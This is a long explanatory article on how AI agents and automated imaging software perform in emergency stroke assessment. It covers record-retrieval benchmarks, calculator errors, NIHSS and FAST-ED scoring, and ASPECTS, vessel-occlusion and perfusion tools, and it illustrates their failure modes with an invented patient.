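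The researchers compared five designs. The best, an agent that could search repeatedly and write code to sort the results, answered 50 percent of the questions correctly with OpenAI's o4-mini. Without the code, the same agent answered only 20 percent correctly, even though it retrieved slightly more of the entries it needed (71 percent instead of 68), so finding the entries was only part of the difficulty. Three other models scored between 44 and 47 percent with the best design. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

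Three of the failures that Lee and colleagues describe would be dangerous in a stroke workup:

- An agent looked for a patient's breathing rate under a widely used standard code. The hospital had stored it under a local code. The agent answered that no such measurement existed.
- An agent had to count prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach medicine. It retrieved all 77 prescriptions but looked for the drug's name in the wrong field, because each name was in a separate linked entry. It answered zero, and the correct answer was one.
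- An agent had to count measurements of output from an ostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen. It searched the list of procedures instead of the list of measurements and answered zero. The correct answer was 68.

In each case the agent reported that something was absent. In a stroke workup, "no anticoagulant prescriptions" would look like a medical finding even if the search had failed. If the invented patient had been taking the anticoagulant apixaban, the mistake the agent made with famotidine would have left apixaban out of her history and hidden a strong reason to withhold thrombolysis. Questions about medicines were also among the hardest, and o4-mini answered only about 5 percent of them correctly with three of the five designs.

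A practical safeguard is to display what the agent examined. A list of the drug names it had read would have exposed the famotidine error immediately, because all 77 names would have been blank. Treating every empty search as a fault would be less practical, because the correct answer to about 24 percent of the questions was empty.

Agents also sometimes failed to separate the current hospital stay from earlier ones. This matters most for a patient who has had a stroke before, because the earlier admission will have its own CT report, NIHSS score and time of last known well, all in the same format as today's.

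### Finding the right note and misreading it

Liu and colleagues tested agents on 100 longer tasks, adapted from real written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford. Physicians reviewed every task. The agent had to search the record, reach a judgment, place orders and write a note, which took about 27 tool calls on average. The benchmark divides the tasks into 670 checkpoints, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of that task's checkpoints.

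GPT-5.5 did best of the twelve models, completing 46.3 percent of tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all three attempts for only 28 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with 31.7 percent on a single attempt. The grading is strict, and a sensible plan can fail for leaving out one monitoring instruction. The tasks also don't closely resemble emergency stroke care, since only three came from neurology and none required the agent to process an image.

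On average across the models, 50.4 percent of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 18.8 percent order placement, 18.4 percent documentation and 12.4 percent data retrieval. Liu and colleagues conclude that interpretation is the main bottleneck. They may well be right, but these shares also depend on how many checkpoints test each skill, so we can't infer from them that agents are worse at reasoning than at data retrieval. The researchers examined the two leading models more closely and found that most reasoning failures were omissions, such as a missing dose or safety warning, and that outright wrong conclusions were rare.

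One of the rare wrong conclusions is particularly relevant to stroke. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, which meant her body produced too little of the hormone cortisol. She had the secondary form, in which the adrenal glands don't receive the right signal from the pituitary, rather than the primary form, in which the glands themselves are damaged. Long-term use of steroid eye drops and opioids had caused her condition.

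The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, retrieved a telephone note that identified a patient's disease as secondary and gave the cause. It described the note as "very informative", but then wrote a management plan that diagnosed the primary form, citing a high level of renin, a substance involved in controlling blood pressure. The plan recommended fludrocortisone, which patients with the secondary form don't need. The drug can also raise blood pressure, and the patient's was already high.

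Some of the agent's searches also failed. A search for E27.4 returned nothing, even though the diagnosis list the agent had already retrieved contained E27.40, the code for unspecified adrenal insufficiency. These failures don't explain the misdiagnosis, because the agent had the decisive note.

A stroke agent could likewise retrieve the daughter's statement and the neighbor's, and still write "onset 2 hours ago". Its trajectory would show that it had opened the right notes, so a check of retrieval alone would miss the error. To catch it, software or a person would have to compare the value in the draft with the sentence it came from. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 came partly from following the chart more closely. In another task, the Claude agent wrote that a patient was not taking a type of acid-reducing medicine that the chart listed.

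### Correct arithmetic with wrong inputs

Once the agent has the values, it can pass them to a calculator, which will do the arithmetic correctly. The call can still fail in four ways:

| Error | Stroke example | What the calculator returns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The agent enters 2 hours since last known well instead of 9 | "Within 4.5 hours" |
| Wrong unit | The agent enters a weight of 150 pounds (68 kg) as 150 kg | An alteplase dose of 90 mg, the maximum, instead of 61 mg |
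| Wrong category | The agent enters an arm that makes some effort against gravity as one that makes none | An NIHSS one point too high |
| Wrong calculator | Asked about the severity of the stroke, the agent calculates the yearly risk of stroke from an irregular heartbeat | A valid score for a different question |

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, measured how often language models make errors like these. They started from MedCalc-Bench, a collection of medical calculation problems, and removed 108 faulty cases, leaving 940. The original grading covered only the final answer and accepted numerical answers within 5 percent of the correct value. The researchers also graded the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's note and the arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 percent. Some of the fall comes from a tighter numerical tolerance, but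 the researchers also found answers that were correct despite faulty working.

The models then received a lookup tool for formulas and the ability to run code. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One answer can contain several errors.

| Type of error | Model alone | With formulas and code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 74 |
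| Required value missing | 308 | 131 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 223 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 237 |
| Unit not converted properly | 204 | 83 |
| Adjustment for sex, age or similar omitted or misapplied | 148 | 43 |
| Rounding | 11 | 22 |

Arithmetic errors fell by 83 percent, but wrong values taken from the note fell by only 21 percent. A calculator can't detect that the agent entered yesterday's creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, instead of today's. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the models a hospital would use now, so its error counts are a poor guide to theirs. The pattern probably carries over, because better arithmetic can't correct a wrong input in any model. The grading is also imperfect. Another language model did it and agreed with human experts on the extracted values in 78 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent agreement between two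 experts.

Formulas and code helped less with scores that depend on rules and judgment than with equations. On rule-based scores, GPT-4o reached 51 percent accuracy with them, and 62 percent when it instead saw one worked example for the same calculator. The NIHSS is a rule-based score, and adding up its points is easier than assigning them.

*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test because it also checks whether agents choose the right calculators. It has 2,268 cases and 77 calculators, including one for the NIHSS. Some requests name the calculator, while others describe only a clinical goal that may require several calculators.

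Zhao and colleagues' own agent, running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, computed 80.2 percent of scores correctly when the request named a single calculator, but 59.5 percent when the agent had to choose several itself. In the single-calculator cases, wrong values and wrong categories made up 854 of the 936 errors counted. In the cases that needed several calculators, 883 of 1,120 errors involved a missing, wrong or unnecessary calculator. These counts are best treated as rough proportions, because Zhao and colleagues say they come from a manual review of only 50 failed cases, which is hard to reconcile with such large numbers.

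Correct scores could also hide wrong inputs. In the single-calculator cases, the agent's accuracy was 80.2 percent for final scores but only 53.6 percent for extracting the inputs. Some extraction errors evidently didn't change the patient's score, but similar errors might change another patient's.

Before the agent runs a calculator, four automatic checks test whether every input is present, has the right type, belongs to the allowed categories and uses the right unit. A language model then compares the inputs with the patient's notes. Zhao and colleagues removed this whole stage in a test on 62 cases in which one calculator used the result of another. The share of correct final scores fell from 75.8 to 64.5 percent, a drop of about seven cases.

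In the invented patient's workup, "2 hours" would pass all four automatic checks because it is present, it is a number, its unit is right, and the category check doesn't apply. Only the comparison with her notes could catch the error, and only if the model doing the comparison distinguished the time the neighbor found her from the time the stroke began.

### How the NIHSS works

The NIHSS has 15 scored items, including alertness, eye movement, vision, facial movement, the strength of each arm and leg, sensation and language. Most items run from 0 to 2 or 3, and each limb from 0 to 4. The invented patient gets 2 points because she can't answer either orientation question, 2 for a partly paralyzed face, and 4 each for an arm and a leg that don't move at all. Severe aphasia, a loss of language, adds 2, and having no speech adds 2 on the articulation item, for a total of 16.

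The examiner scores what the patient does, without coaching her or guessing what she could do. The patient has to hold each arm up for ten seconds and each leg for five. A patient who can't speak gets the maximum of 3 for language only if she also fails to follow simple commands, which is why the invented patient gets 2.

A typical note might describe her as "aphasic, right facial droop, right hemiplegia". Hemiplegia means paralysis of one side, so an agent could reasonably give 4 points each for the arm and leg. The facial droop and the aphasia could each be worth 1 to 3 points. The note has nothing about the orientation questions or articulation. If the agent scores whatever the note omits as normal, its total will fall between 10 and 14, below the correct 16.

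The invented patient would still meet the thrombectomy minimum of 6, but a patient with a true score of 7 could lose two points the same way and appear ineligible. Requiring every input could even encourage the error, since the agent can comply by entering "normal" for items nobody tested. The calculator should accept "not documented" and return a range instead of a single total.

Zhao and colleagues publish a worked case that includes an NIHSS calculation. The agent's first reading of the notes recorded severe dysarthria, meaning speech too slurred to understand, and a series of normal findings. Severe dysarthria scores 2 points on the standard scale, but the final total was 1, labeled "Minor Stroke". A doctor who saw only that total would have no reason to suspect an error. Either the agent later changed the finding to a milder one or the calculator gave it too few points, and the published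 record omits the step that would show which.

The agent in that case also took the patient's modified Rankin score from a later outpatient visit, which was appropriate because the request asked about recovery. The same choice would be wrong in the invented patient's workup, because the thrombectomy criteria require the score from before the stroke.

Video and audio could supply some of what written notes leave out. A camera can capture facial movement, eye position and an arm drifting downward, and a microphone can capture slurred speech. Someone still has to touch the patient to test sensation and present objects on each side to test vision. An agent could guide that person and record the answers, but its score would depend on how well the person did the examination.

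### Assessment before the hospital

Acosta and colleagues tested this kind of guidance with FAST-ED, a simpler scale than the NIHSS, designed for use before hospital arrival. It scores five signs: facial palsy, arm weakness, speech problems, eyes fixed to one side, and denial or neglect, in which the patient doesn't recognize the weakness or even the weak arm. The volunteers described what they saw to the voice agent and recorded videos of the face and arms. An assessment took just over six minutes on average.

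The system scored 42 of the 50 signs correctly, but the total was right in only five of the ten cases. It recognized six of seven strokes and three of four likely large vessel occlusions, but it also classified two of the three patients with other conditions as having strokes. In the transcript with the disputed time, the agent reported a score of "5 out of 7", although FAST-ED has a maximum of 9. The study used models from late 2024 and early 2025, and voice models have improved since.

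Some mistakes concerned anticoagulants. In one case, the volunteer mentioned a diabetes medicine, and the system recorded an anticoagulant that the patient didn't take. In another, it omitted the time of the last dose. An invented anticoagulant could lead a doctor to withhold thrombolysis, and without the dose time, the doctor can't judge the risk.

In one case, the agent recorded arm weakness even though the volunteer had explicitly reported none, and this error led it to record denial or neglect as well. The test for denial checks whether the patient recognizes the weak arm, so it makes little sense when neither arm is weak. In a different case, the agent never asked about denial or neglect.

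A physician experienced in stroke then reviewed all ten reports with their transcripts and videos, and reached the correct diagnosis every time. The physician's FAST-ED score was correct in nine cases and one point too low in the case with the skipped test, which could not be scored afterward. The volunteers, who were in a poor position to notice the agent's mistakes, rated their confidence in the assessments at a median of 4.5 out of 5. The physician rated using the reports for preliminary decisions at 3 out of 5 or higher in only four of the ten cases, partly because of the scoring and medication errors.

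Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StrokeGuard*, tried to prevent some of these mistakes through software design. Their system covers only the face, arms and speech. It separates requests for help from evidence about the patient, and the part that answers questions can't change the medical findings. In an illustrative dialogue, a relative asks whether a crooked smile would be serious. An agent without this separation records the question as a facial abnormality and moves on to the arms before the patient has smiled.

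StrokeGuard also labels each finding with its source. It uses video where possible. If recording a sign fails, it accepts a written description of that sign only, and the description can't replace a completed video result. Source labels would also suit the last-known-well time, because a doctor needs to know whether it came from the daughter's phone call or from the neighbor's discovery.

In a small evaluation, twelve people assessed an actor playing a stroke patient, some with StrokeGuard and some with a paper form. Those using StrokeGuard rated the experience higher and finished in 81 seconds on average, compared with 116 for the paper form. Yang and colleagues do not report how often either group identified the signs correctly, so it is unclear whether the faster assessments were as accurate.

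## Automated reading of the CT and the CT angiogram

After the invented patient is scanned, one program scores the damage on her plain head CT and another looks for a blocked artery on her CT angiogram. Hospitals already use both kinds of program, and researchers have tested them on thousands of stroke patients, so the evidence is much better than it is for agents. But the makers sell these programs as support for doctors who also look at the images, and an agent working only from the results doesn't see the images.

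### How software computes an ASPECTS

The middle cerebral artery, which is blocked in the invented patient, supplies all ten ASPECTS regions. Three lie deep in the brain (the caudate nucleus, lentiform nucleus and internal capsule), one is a fold of cortex called the insular ribbon, and six are areas of outer cortex labeled M1 to M6. Early damage makes a region look slightly darker or swollen on the scan. The invented patient scores 8 because two regions, such as the insular ribbon and the lentiform nucleus, show damage.

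Labels such as M1 could easily cause a mistake, because M1 is an area of cortex in the ASPECTS score but the first segment of the middle cerebral artery on the CT angiogram. A doctor looking at the scan can tell which one a colleague means. An agent that receives only the words "M1 affected" has to guess, and could mistake damaged cortex for a treatable clot.

An ASPECTS score of 10 does not rule out a stroke. Mair, White and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of e‐ASPECTS Software for Interpreting Brain CT in Stroke*, collected early CT scans from 4,100 patients in nine earlier studies. Ischemic stroke was the final diagnosis for 78 percent of the patients, but experts could see fresh ischemic damage on only 30 percent of the scans. The score also covers only the middle cerebral artery's territory, so a stroke elsewhere doesn't lower it.

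Products compute the score differently. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Imaging in Emergency Settings* (2025) reports that RAPID ASPECTS classifies the regions by machine learning and takes two to four minutes. *Influence of deep learning image reconstruction and adaptive statistical iterative reconstruction-V* (2026) describes StrokeSENS as using a neural network to outline tissue with early damage. The maker of StrokeSENS recommends image slices 2.5 mm thick, whereas Mair and colleagues gave Brainomix's e-ASPECTS the thinnest slices they had, to stay close to its specifications. An agent choosing between two versions of the same scan therefore needs to know which product it is calling.

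### How often the score is right

Mair and colleagues paid for the software with academic funds and compared its scores with experts' scores on 3,035 scans. The scores were identical on 46 percent of the scans, within one point on 69 percent and within two on 82 percent. The mean difference was only 0.06 points, because the software's high and low errors nearly canceled out.

Despite that average, the software and the experts often disagreed about whether a scan fell below the thrombectomy threshold of 6. Experts scored 300 scans below 6, and the software agreed on only 125 of them, a sensitivity of 42 percent. The software also gave a score below 6 to 134 scans that the experts had scored at 6 or above, so the experts agreed with only about half of its scores below 6.

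Specificity at this threshold was 95 percent overall, but it fell to 90 percent in patients whose plain CT showed an unusually bright artery, a sign of a large clot. A patient like the invented one might therefore have roughly a one-in-ten chance of being incorrectly scored below 6. Such a score could have kept a patient from getting the procedure when Mair and colleagues wrote, though the 2026 guideline is less strict. An incorrect score of 6 or higher would make an agent report that a badly damaged brain meets the standard criterion.

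Experts often disagree about early damage, so their readings are an imperfect standard for judging software. *Human Readers versus AI-Based Systems in ASPECTS Scoring for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Azzam, Hadadi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 studies that used follow-up scans or a consensus of readers as the reference. Agreement with the reference was 0.72 for software and 0.62 for individual experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, and their results varied widely.

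Some of the software's apparent errors may therefore be real damage that the experts overlooked. Mair and colleagues found some support for this when they used the final diagnosis as the reference. The software found signs of ischemia in 68 percent of patients who had an ischemic stroke, compared with 58 percent for experts. But it also gave false alarms in 26 percent of patients without one, compared with 5 percent for experts.

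The total also hides which regions the software reads less well. In the pooled studies, software detected more of the damage in the caudate nucleus than experts did (84 percent compared with 71), but less in the insular ribbon (65 percent compared with 76). An agent that passes on only "ASPECTS 8" leaves out the list of ten regions that would prompt a doctor to check the insular ribbon.

More recent results leave the accuracy of e-ASPECTS uncertain. *Assessing the eligibility of Brainomix e-ASPECTS for acute stroke imaging* (2025) reports an accuracy of 96.3 percent in a broad group of patients with suspected stroke. The study it names as its closest comparison, by Mallon and colleagues, found an accuracy of 77 percent and a sensitivity of only 57 percent. Because the published figures differ so much, a hospital should test the software on its own scans before letting an agent rely on it.

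Running the software again won't expose an error. Mair and colleagues processed 99 scans twice and got the same result for each scan both times. If an agent reruns the software to check a score of 4, it will probably get another 4, which it shouldn't treat as confirmation.

Giving e-ASPECTS the affected side of the brain helps. In 1,052 patients, the software marked the opposite side from the experts 38 times without this information and 3 times with it. An agent could supply the side from the examination, but it would have to enter "left" for the invented patient, because her right-sided weakness comes from the left side of her brain. If it copied "right" from the note, it could direct the software to the wrong half of the scan.

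### Bleeding on the same scan

The software also looks for bleeding, which would rule out thrombolysis. In the test by Mair and colleagues, e-ASPECTS detected 94 percent of hemorrhages but also reported bleeding in 17 percent of patients without it, a total of 531 false alarms. The experts missed no hemorrhages and raised one false alarm, though their accuracy is somewhat overstated because the final diagnosis drew partly on the same scans.

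With a doctor present, a false report of bleeding leads only to a second look at the scan, but an agent that accepted the report without checking it would tell the team to withhold thrombolysis from a patient who might benefit. A missed bleed is rarer but more dangerous. Mair and colleagues advise experts always to check the CT for hemorrhage themselves, but an agent that can't see the scan can't do that.

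### How software finds a blocked artery

A clot reduces the contrast reaching the vessels beyond it, so they show up faintly or not at all on a CT angiogram. RAPID LVO relies mainly on this sign and raises an alert when the density of visible vessels falls below a threshold (Soun, Zolyan and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*). Other products calculate the probability of an occlusion.

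Products also differ in what they send back. Some send an alert to the stroke team's phones with the images attached. StrokeViewer, described in *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (2023), also locates the occlusion and assesses the collaterals, smaller vessels that can carry blood around a blockage. An alert that gives only the side of the occlusion wouldn't be enough for the invented patient, because the thrombectomy recommendation depends on which artery is blocked.

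Detectors perform best on occlusions in the large vessels at the front of the brain. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of four commercial products, gives typical sensitivities of 78 to 97 percent and specificities of 74 to 97 percent for the internal carotid and M1. Some of these figures come from vendor-initiated studies. In one comparison of 50 patients, Aidoc's product missed 22 percent of occlusions and RapidAI's missed 26 percent.

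Detection software performs worse farther along the artery. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (2026) compared two products' errors on the same patients. Each missed nine occlusions, including several in the M2 branches just beyond M1, where collaterals or a still-normal vessel density probably hid the clot. Six of the nine were the same for both products, so adding a second detector would protect less than one might expect. Both products also mistook a narrowed M1 for a blocked one.

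The weakest results are for the posterior circulation, which supplies the back of the brain and the brainstem. Mellander, Hillal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software*, tested a detector on 400 patients at a Swedish hospital. According to *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026), the detector found none of the posterior occlusions. There were few such occlusions, and the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 0 to 20 percent, but even 20 percent would be too low to rule out a clot.

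Poor detection of clots outside the main front arteries affects many treated patients. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 percent of 911 thrombectomy patients in western Sweden had a clot in M2, in a smaller front branch or in the posterior circulation. RAPID LVO had no US approval for any of these sites at the time of the study by Soun and colleagues.

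### What an alert is worth

Soun and colleagues tested RAPID LVO on 321 consecutive patients with suspected stroke, of whom 47 had a large vessel occlusion. Sensitivity was 96 percent and specificity 85 percent, but only 53 percent of the alerts were correct. Most patients had no occlusion, so a 15 percent false-alarm rate among them produced nearly as many false alerts as true ones.

The chance that an alert is correct follows from three numbers:

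(sensitivity × share with an occlusion) ÷ [(sensitivity × share with an occlusion) + (1 − specificity) × (share without one)]

If 15 percent of patients have an occlusion, the proportion of positive results that are correct is 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.1275), or 53 percent. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 scans in three groups of patients.

| Share with an occlusion | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed occlusions | Chance an alert is correct | Chance a negative result is wrong |
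|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 480 | 75 | 20 | 86% | 4.5% |
| 15% | 144 | 128 | 6 | 53% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 48 | 143 | 2 | 25% | 0.2% |

A hospital that scans everyone with sudden dizziness might be near the bottom row, where three out of four alerts are wrong. Published tests can be near the top row because of how their patients were selected. Mellander and colleagues added 200 thrombectomy patients to their sample, so 54 percent of the patients in it had an occlusion. That is a sensible way to study sensitivity, but the share of correct alerts in such a sample is a poor guide to the share in an ordinary emergency department.

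The calculation also applies to individual patients. The invented patient can't speak or move her right side, so an occlusion was likely before anyone scanned her. If half the patients with her symptoms have an occlusion, an alert is probably correct, but about 1 in 22 negative results would be wrong. An agent that gives every negative result the same weight would rely on it too much for the patients most likely to need thrombectomy.

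Specificity in practice also varies with the patients. Soun and colleagues found that most false alarms came from places where an artery changed width, such as a narrowing. They suggest that their patient mix may have raised the false-alarm rate, because more than a third of the patients were Asian or Pacific Islander, a population in which narrowed brain arteries are more common.

### What a line of text leaves out

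Suppose a patient has a clot in the basilar artery, the main vessel to the brainstem, and the large vessel occlusion (LVO) detector returns "LVO: negative". The detector may never have assessed that artery. If the agent writes "no large vessel occlusion" in its report, it presents a limit of the software as a finding about the patient. Soun and colleagues' scoring shows how easily this happens. When RAPID LVO reported nothing for a vessel outside its approved range, they counted the result as a true negative. That was a fair way to judge the product, but it would not help a patient with a clot in one of those vessels.

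A missing result can also have several causes. In the test by Mair and colleagues, e-ASPECTS failed to process 429 of the 4,100 scans. The causes included 176 failed uploads, 42 scans that the software couldn't divide into regions, and 25 that it processed as CT angiograms. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Neuroimaging Pathways* (2025) reviewed a study in which another product, RAPID ASPECTS, failed on 22 of 100 scans from patients with large occlusions. The researchers left the failed scans out of the analysis, so the published accuracy applies only to scans the software could process.

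If e-ASPECTS fails on a scan, an agent could reasonably try another version of the scan, as Mair and colleagues did. But that version might have thicker slices, which make e-ASPECTS less accurate. It correctly identified the presence or absence of damage in 73 percent of scans with slices of 1 mm or less and 63 percent of scans with thicker ones. The score doesn't show how thick the slices were, just as it doesn't show whether a scan is outdated. Soun and colleagues excluded angiograms with too little contrast or too much movement, so their figures don't apply to blurred scans, and the text the agent receives may not mention the blur.

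e-ASPECTS also withholds its ischemia result when it detects at least 4 mL of blood. If that detection is a false alarm, the agent receives a wrong report of bleeding and no ASPECTS. It would be a serious mistake to interpret the missing score as a normal one.

Connecting software can just as easily discard how confident a detector was. Yum, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package*, sorted one detector's probabilities into four bands so that doctors could distinguish a borderline result from a near-certain one. Several of the researchers work for the detector's maker, but the idea is sound. If the connecting software converts every probability above 0.5 to "occlusion detected", the agent can't make that distinction.

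Developers could avoid much of this loss by having each tool return a short structured record instead of a sentence. The record would list the vessels or regions assessed, the image series used, any processing failure, the probability and the software version. "Not assessed" and "no occlusion found" would be separate values, and the agent would have to copy the value unchanged into the report.

### The same tools with clinicians present

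Doctors do somewhat better with these programs than without them. In *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians* (2023), doctors' agreement with the reference rose from 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the weaker readers improved most. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* (2025), 21 British clinicians detected occlusions more accurately with software, but the study used only 20 cases and the clinicians' diagnoses did not change significantly.

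*A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* (Urfy and Mir, 2026) cites a study in which ASPECTS software cut physicians' reading time from 131 to 33 seconds and improved their accuracy. The physicians may have saved some of that time by examining the scan less closely, which would matter when the software was wrong.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial that provides the best evidence on treatment times. Four Houston hospitals switched on Viz.ai's detector one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers separate the software's effect from gradual improvements in care. Among 243 patients who had thrombectomy, the procedure started 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival once the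 software was on (95 percent confidence interval, 4.2 to 18.2 minutes).

The alert came with a shared messaging system and images on the team's phones, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from detecting the clot automatically. The staff also knew when the software was running. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 percent, which the researchers couldn't readily explain. Independence at 90 days did not differ significantly, but the trial was probably too small to detect a difference. It also included only patients who had thrombectomy, so it provides no information about false alarms or patients who missed treatment because the software didn't detect their clot.

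Karlsson and colleagues studied 970 thrombectomy patients before and after their region introduced Brainomix's software. The median time from CT to the start of the procedure fell from 47 to 35 minutes after adjustment for differences between the patients. Most of the gain was at smaller hospitals that transfer patients for thrombectomy. At the main stroke center, where the process was already fast, the time didn't change significantly overall. The region didn't use the software's messaging features, so they can't explain the improvement. Automatic perfusion maps may have contributed. The study had no control group, so other causes are also possible. Patients' outcomes didn't measurably improve.

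Faster reports don't always lead to faster treatment. After Soun and colleagues' hospital introduced RAPID LVO, the average time to a radiology report fell from 31 to 22 minutes, mostly because trainees reported sooner. Treatment times didn't change. The stroke team there goes to the scanner with the patient and often reads the images before the alert arrives.

Hemorrhage software has a similar problem. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, cite a prospective study by Savage and colleagues in which software that prioritized scans with suspected bleeding didn't shorten radiologists' turnaround time. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021) suggests a reason. Radiologists opened flagged outpatient scans after a median of 35 minutes, compared with 326 for unflagged ones. In the emergency department the medians were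 14 and 16 minutes, because radiologists were already opening those scans quickly. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) does cite some evidence of a benefit. At one hospital, the average stay for patients with a brain hemorrhage fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days after it adopted such software, although a before-and-after comparison can't show that the software was the cause.

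In the Houston and Swedish studies, the software's results went straight to people who could act on them while the rest of the workup continued. The five-step agent alerts nobody until it has drafted its report, so it could lose the minutes the detector saved. For the invented patient, the detector should alert the stroke team directly as soon as it finds the left M1 occlusion, and the agent can continue with the remaining steps while a doctor opens the angiogram.

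## Perfusion analysis and its failures

While a doctor opens the invented patient's angiogram, the agent goes on to step 3 and requests the volumes of core and penumbra. Software has to calculate both in several stages because no single image contains them, and a fault at any stage can cause a silent error.

### From contrast to a volume

A perfusion scan images the same part of the head repeatedly while a dose of contrast flows through it. *Robust Quantification of Affected Brain Volume from Computed Tomography Perfusion* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used scans with 30 rounds of images, one every 1.5 seconds. For each voxel, a small block of the image, the software plots brightness against time. In healthy tissue, this curve rises as the contrast arrives, peaks, and falls as the contrast washes out.

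The curve depends on blood flow, but also on how the contrast arrived. A short, dense pulse produces a taller curve than one that has spread out on the way, even if the flow is the same. The software therefore picks an artery and uses its curve, the arterial input function, as a record of what went in. It also picks a vein that drains the brain, mainly to correct the scale of the arterial curve. The three quantities fit together like this:

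tissue(t) = flow × ∫ artery(u) × residue(t − u) du, with u running from 0 to t

The residue function is the share of the contrast still in the tissue a given time after it arrived. The integral, called a convolution, adds up all the contrast that has arrived so far and counts only the part that is still there. Here is an example with made-up numbers and a flow of 0.5:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
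| Contrast in the artery | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Residue after this many seconds | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast in the tissue | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

At second 1, 20 units have just arrived, and half of the 10 that arrived a second earlier remain. Multiplying their sum by the flow gives the amount in the tissue: 0.5 × (20 + 5) = 12.5.

The software has to work backwards from the artery and tissue curves to recover the flow and the residue, a step called deconvolution. Kim and colleagues write the equation as a matrix with one row per time point and invert it by singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into simpler components. Some components greatly magnify image noise, so programs suppress them, and the result depends partly on how strongly they do so. A block-circulant version of the method works better when contrast arrives later in some parts of the brain than in others.

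Deconvolution produces a curve for each voxel, equal to the flow multiplied by the residue. In the example, the curve's values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Its peak height gives the flow, and the time of the peak is Tmax, here 0 seconds. If a clot forced the contrast to detour through smaller vessels and arrive 7 seconds late, the same curve would start 7 seconds later, and Tmax would be 7 seconds.

In the last stage, the software applies cutoffs. RAPID, the program used for much of the trial evidence, classifies a voxel as core if its flow is below 30 percent of the flow on the opposite side of the brain, and as short of blood if its Tmax exceeds 6 seconds. In the example, the voxel with the late contrast has a Tmax of 7 seconds and, if the healthy side has a flow of 1, half the normal flow. It is short of blood but not core, so it is penumbra. The software then adds up the voxels of each kind.

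These cutoffs are conventions. *RAPID perfusion CT in acute ischemic stroke* (Buoso, Bernetti and colleagues, 2026) calls the 30 percent rule an operational definition and not a biological truth. It includes the scan of a 61-year-old woman who had a 40 mL core and 125 mL of tissue short of blood at the usual cutoffs. The volume short of blood would be 182 mL with a Tmax cutoff of 4 seconds and 56 mL with a cutoff of 10 seconds. Her core would shrink to 0 mL if flow had to be below 20 percent instead of 30. An early version of RAPID used a Tmax cutoff of 2 seconds, according to *The Application of Software "Rapid Processing of Perfusion and Diffusion"*, so an old volume in a patient's record may not mean the same thing as a new one.

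### The mismatch and the DEFUSE-3 limits

The hypothetical patient has 110 mL of tissue short of blood, including the 20 mL core, so the mismatch is 90 mL. DEFUSE-3, the 2018 trial of thrombectomy 6 to 16 hours after onset, set limits on the core, the mismatch, and the ratio of the total volume short of blood to the core. The table applies these limits to the correct result and to a failed analysis that returns a core of 85 mL.

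| DEFUSE-3 limit | Correct analysis | Failed analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Core below 70 mL | 20 mL: met | 85 mL: not met |
| Mismatch of at least 15 mL | 110 − 20 = 90 mL: met | 110 − 85 = 25 mL: met |
| Ratio of at least 1.8 | 110 ÷ 20 = 5.5: met | 110 ÷ 85 = about 1.3: not met |

The current guideline doesn't require perfusion imaging for a patient like her, but an agent that applied the trial's limits would report that she doesn't qualify. She has 110 mL of tissue short of blood, so she would fail the trial's ratio requirement if the reported core passed 61 mL, which would be an overestimate of more than 41 mL. For a patient with the same 110 mL but a true core of 60 mL, an overestimate of 2 mL would be enough.

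The ratio is also unstable when the core is very small. Buoso and colleagues describe a woman with a 3 mL core and 128 mL of tissue short of blood, a ratio of 42.7. If the software had measured the core as 1 mL, the ratio would have been 128, with no important difference in her brain. A core of 0 mL is a common result, and it makes the ratio undefined. An agent that calculates the ratio itself needs a rule for this case, or it may treat the division error as missing data.

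### What makes the volumes wrong

Patient movement harms the analysis most. When the head shifts between images, a voxel contains one piece of brain at one moment and a different piece at the next, so its curve jumps for reasons unrelated to blood flow. Software corrects for small shifts but not always for sudden ones. Movement can create patches of apparent blood shortage that don't follow the territory of any artery, or it can hide a real core. Buoso and colleagues describe a 79-year-old man, paralyzed on the right side, whose head moved sharply several times during the scan. RAPID reported a core of 0 mL and no tissue above the 6-second cutoff. They warn that such a result can appear even when the damage is plainly visible on the ordinary CT.

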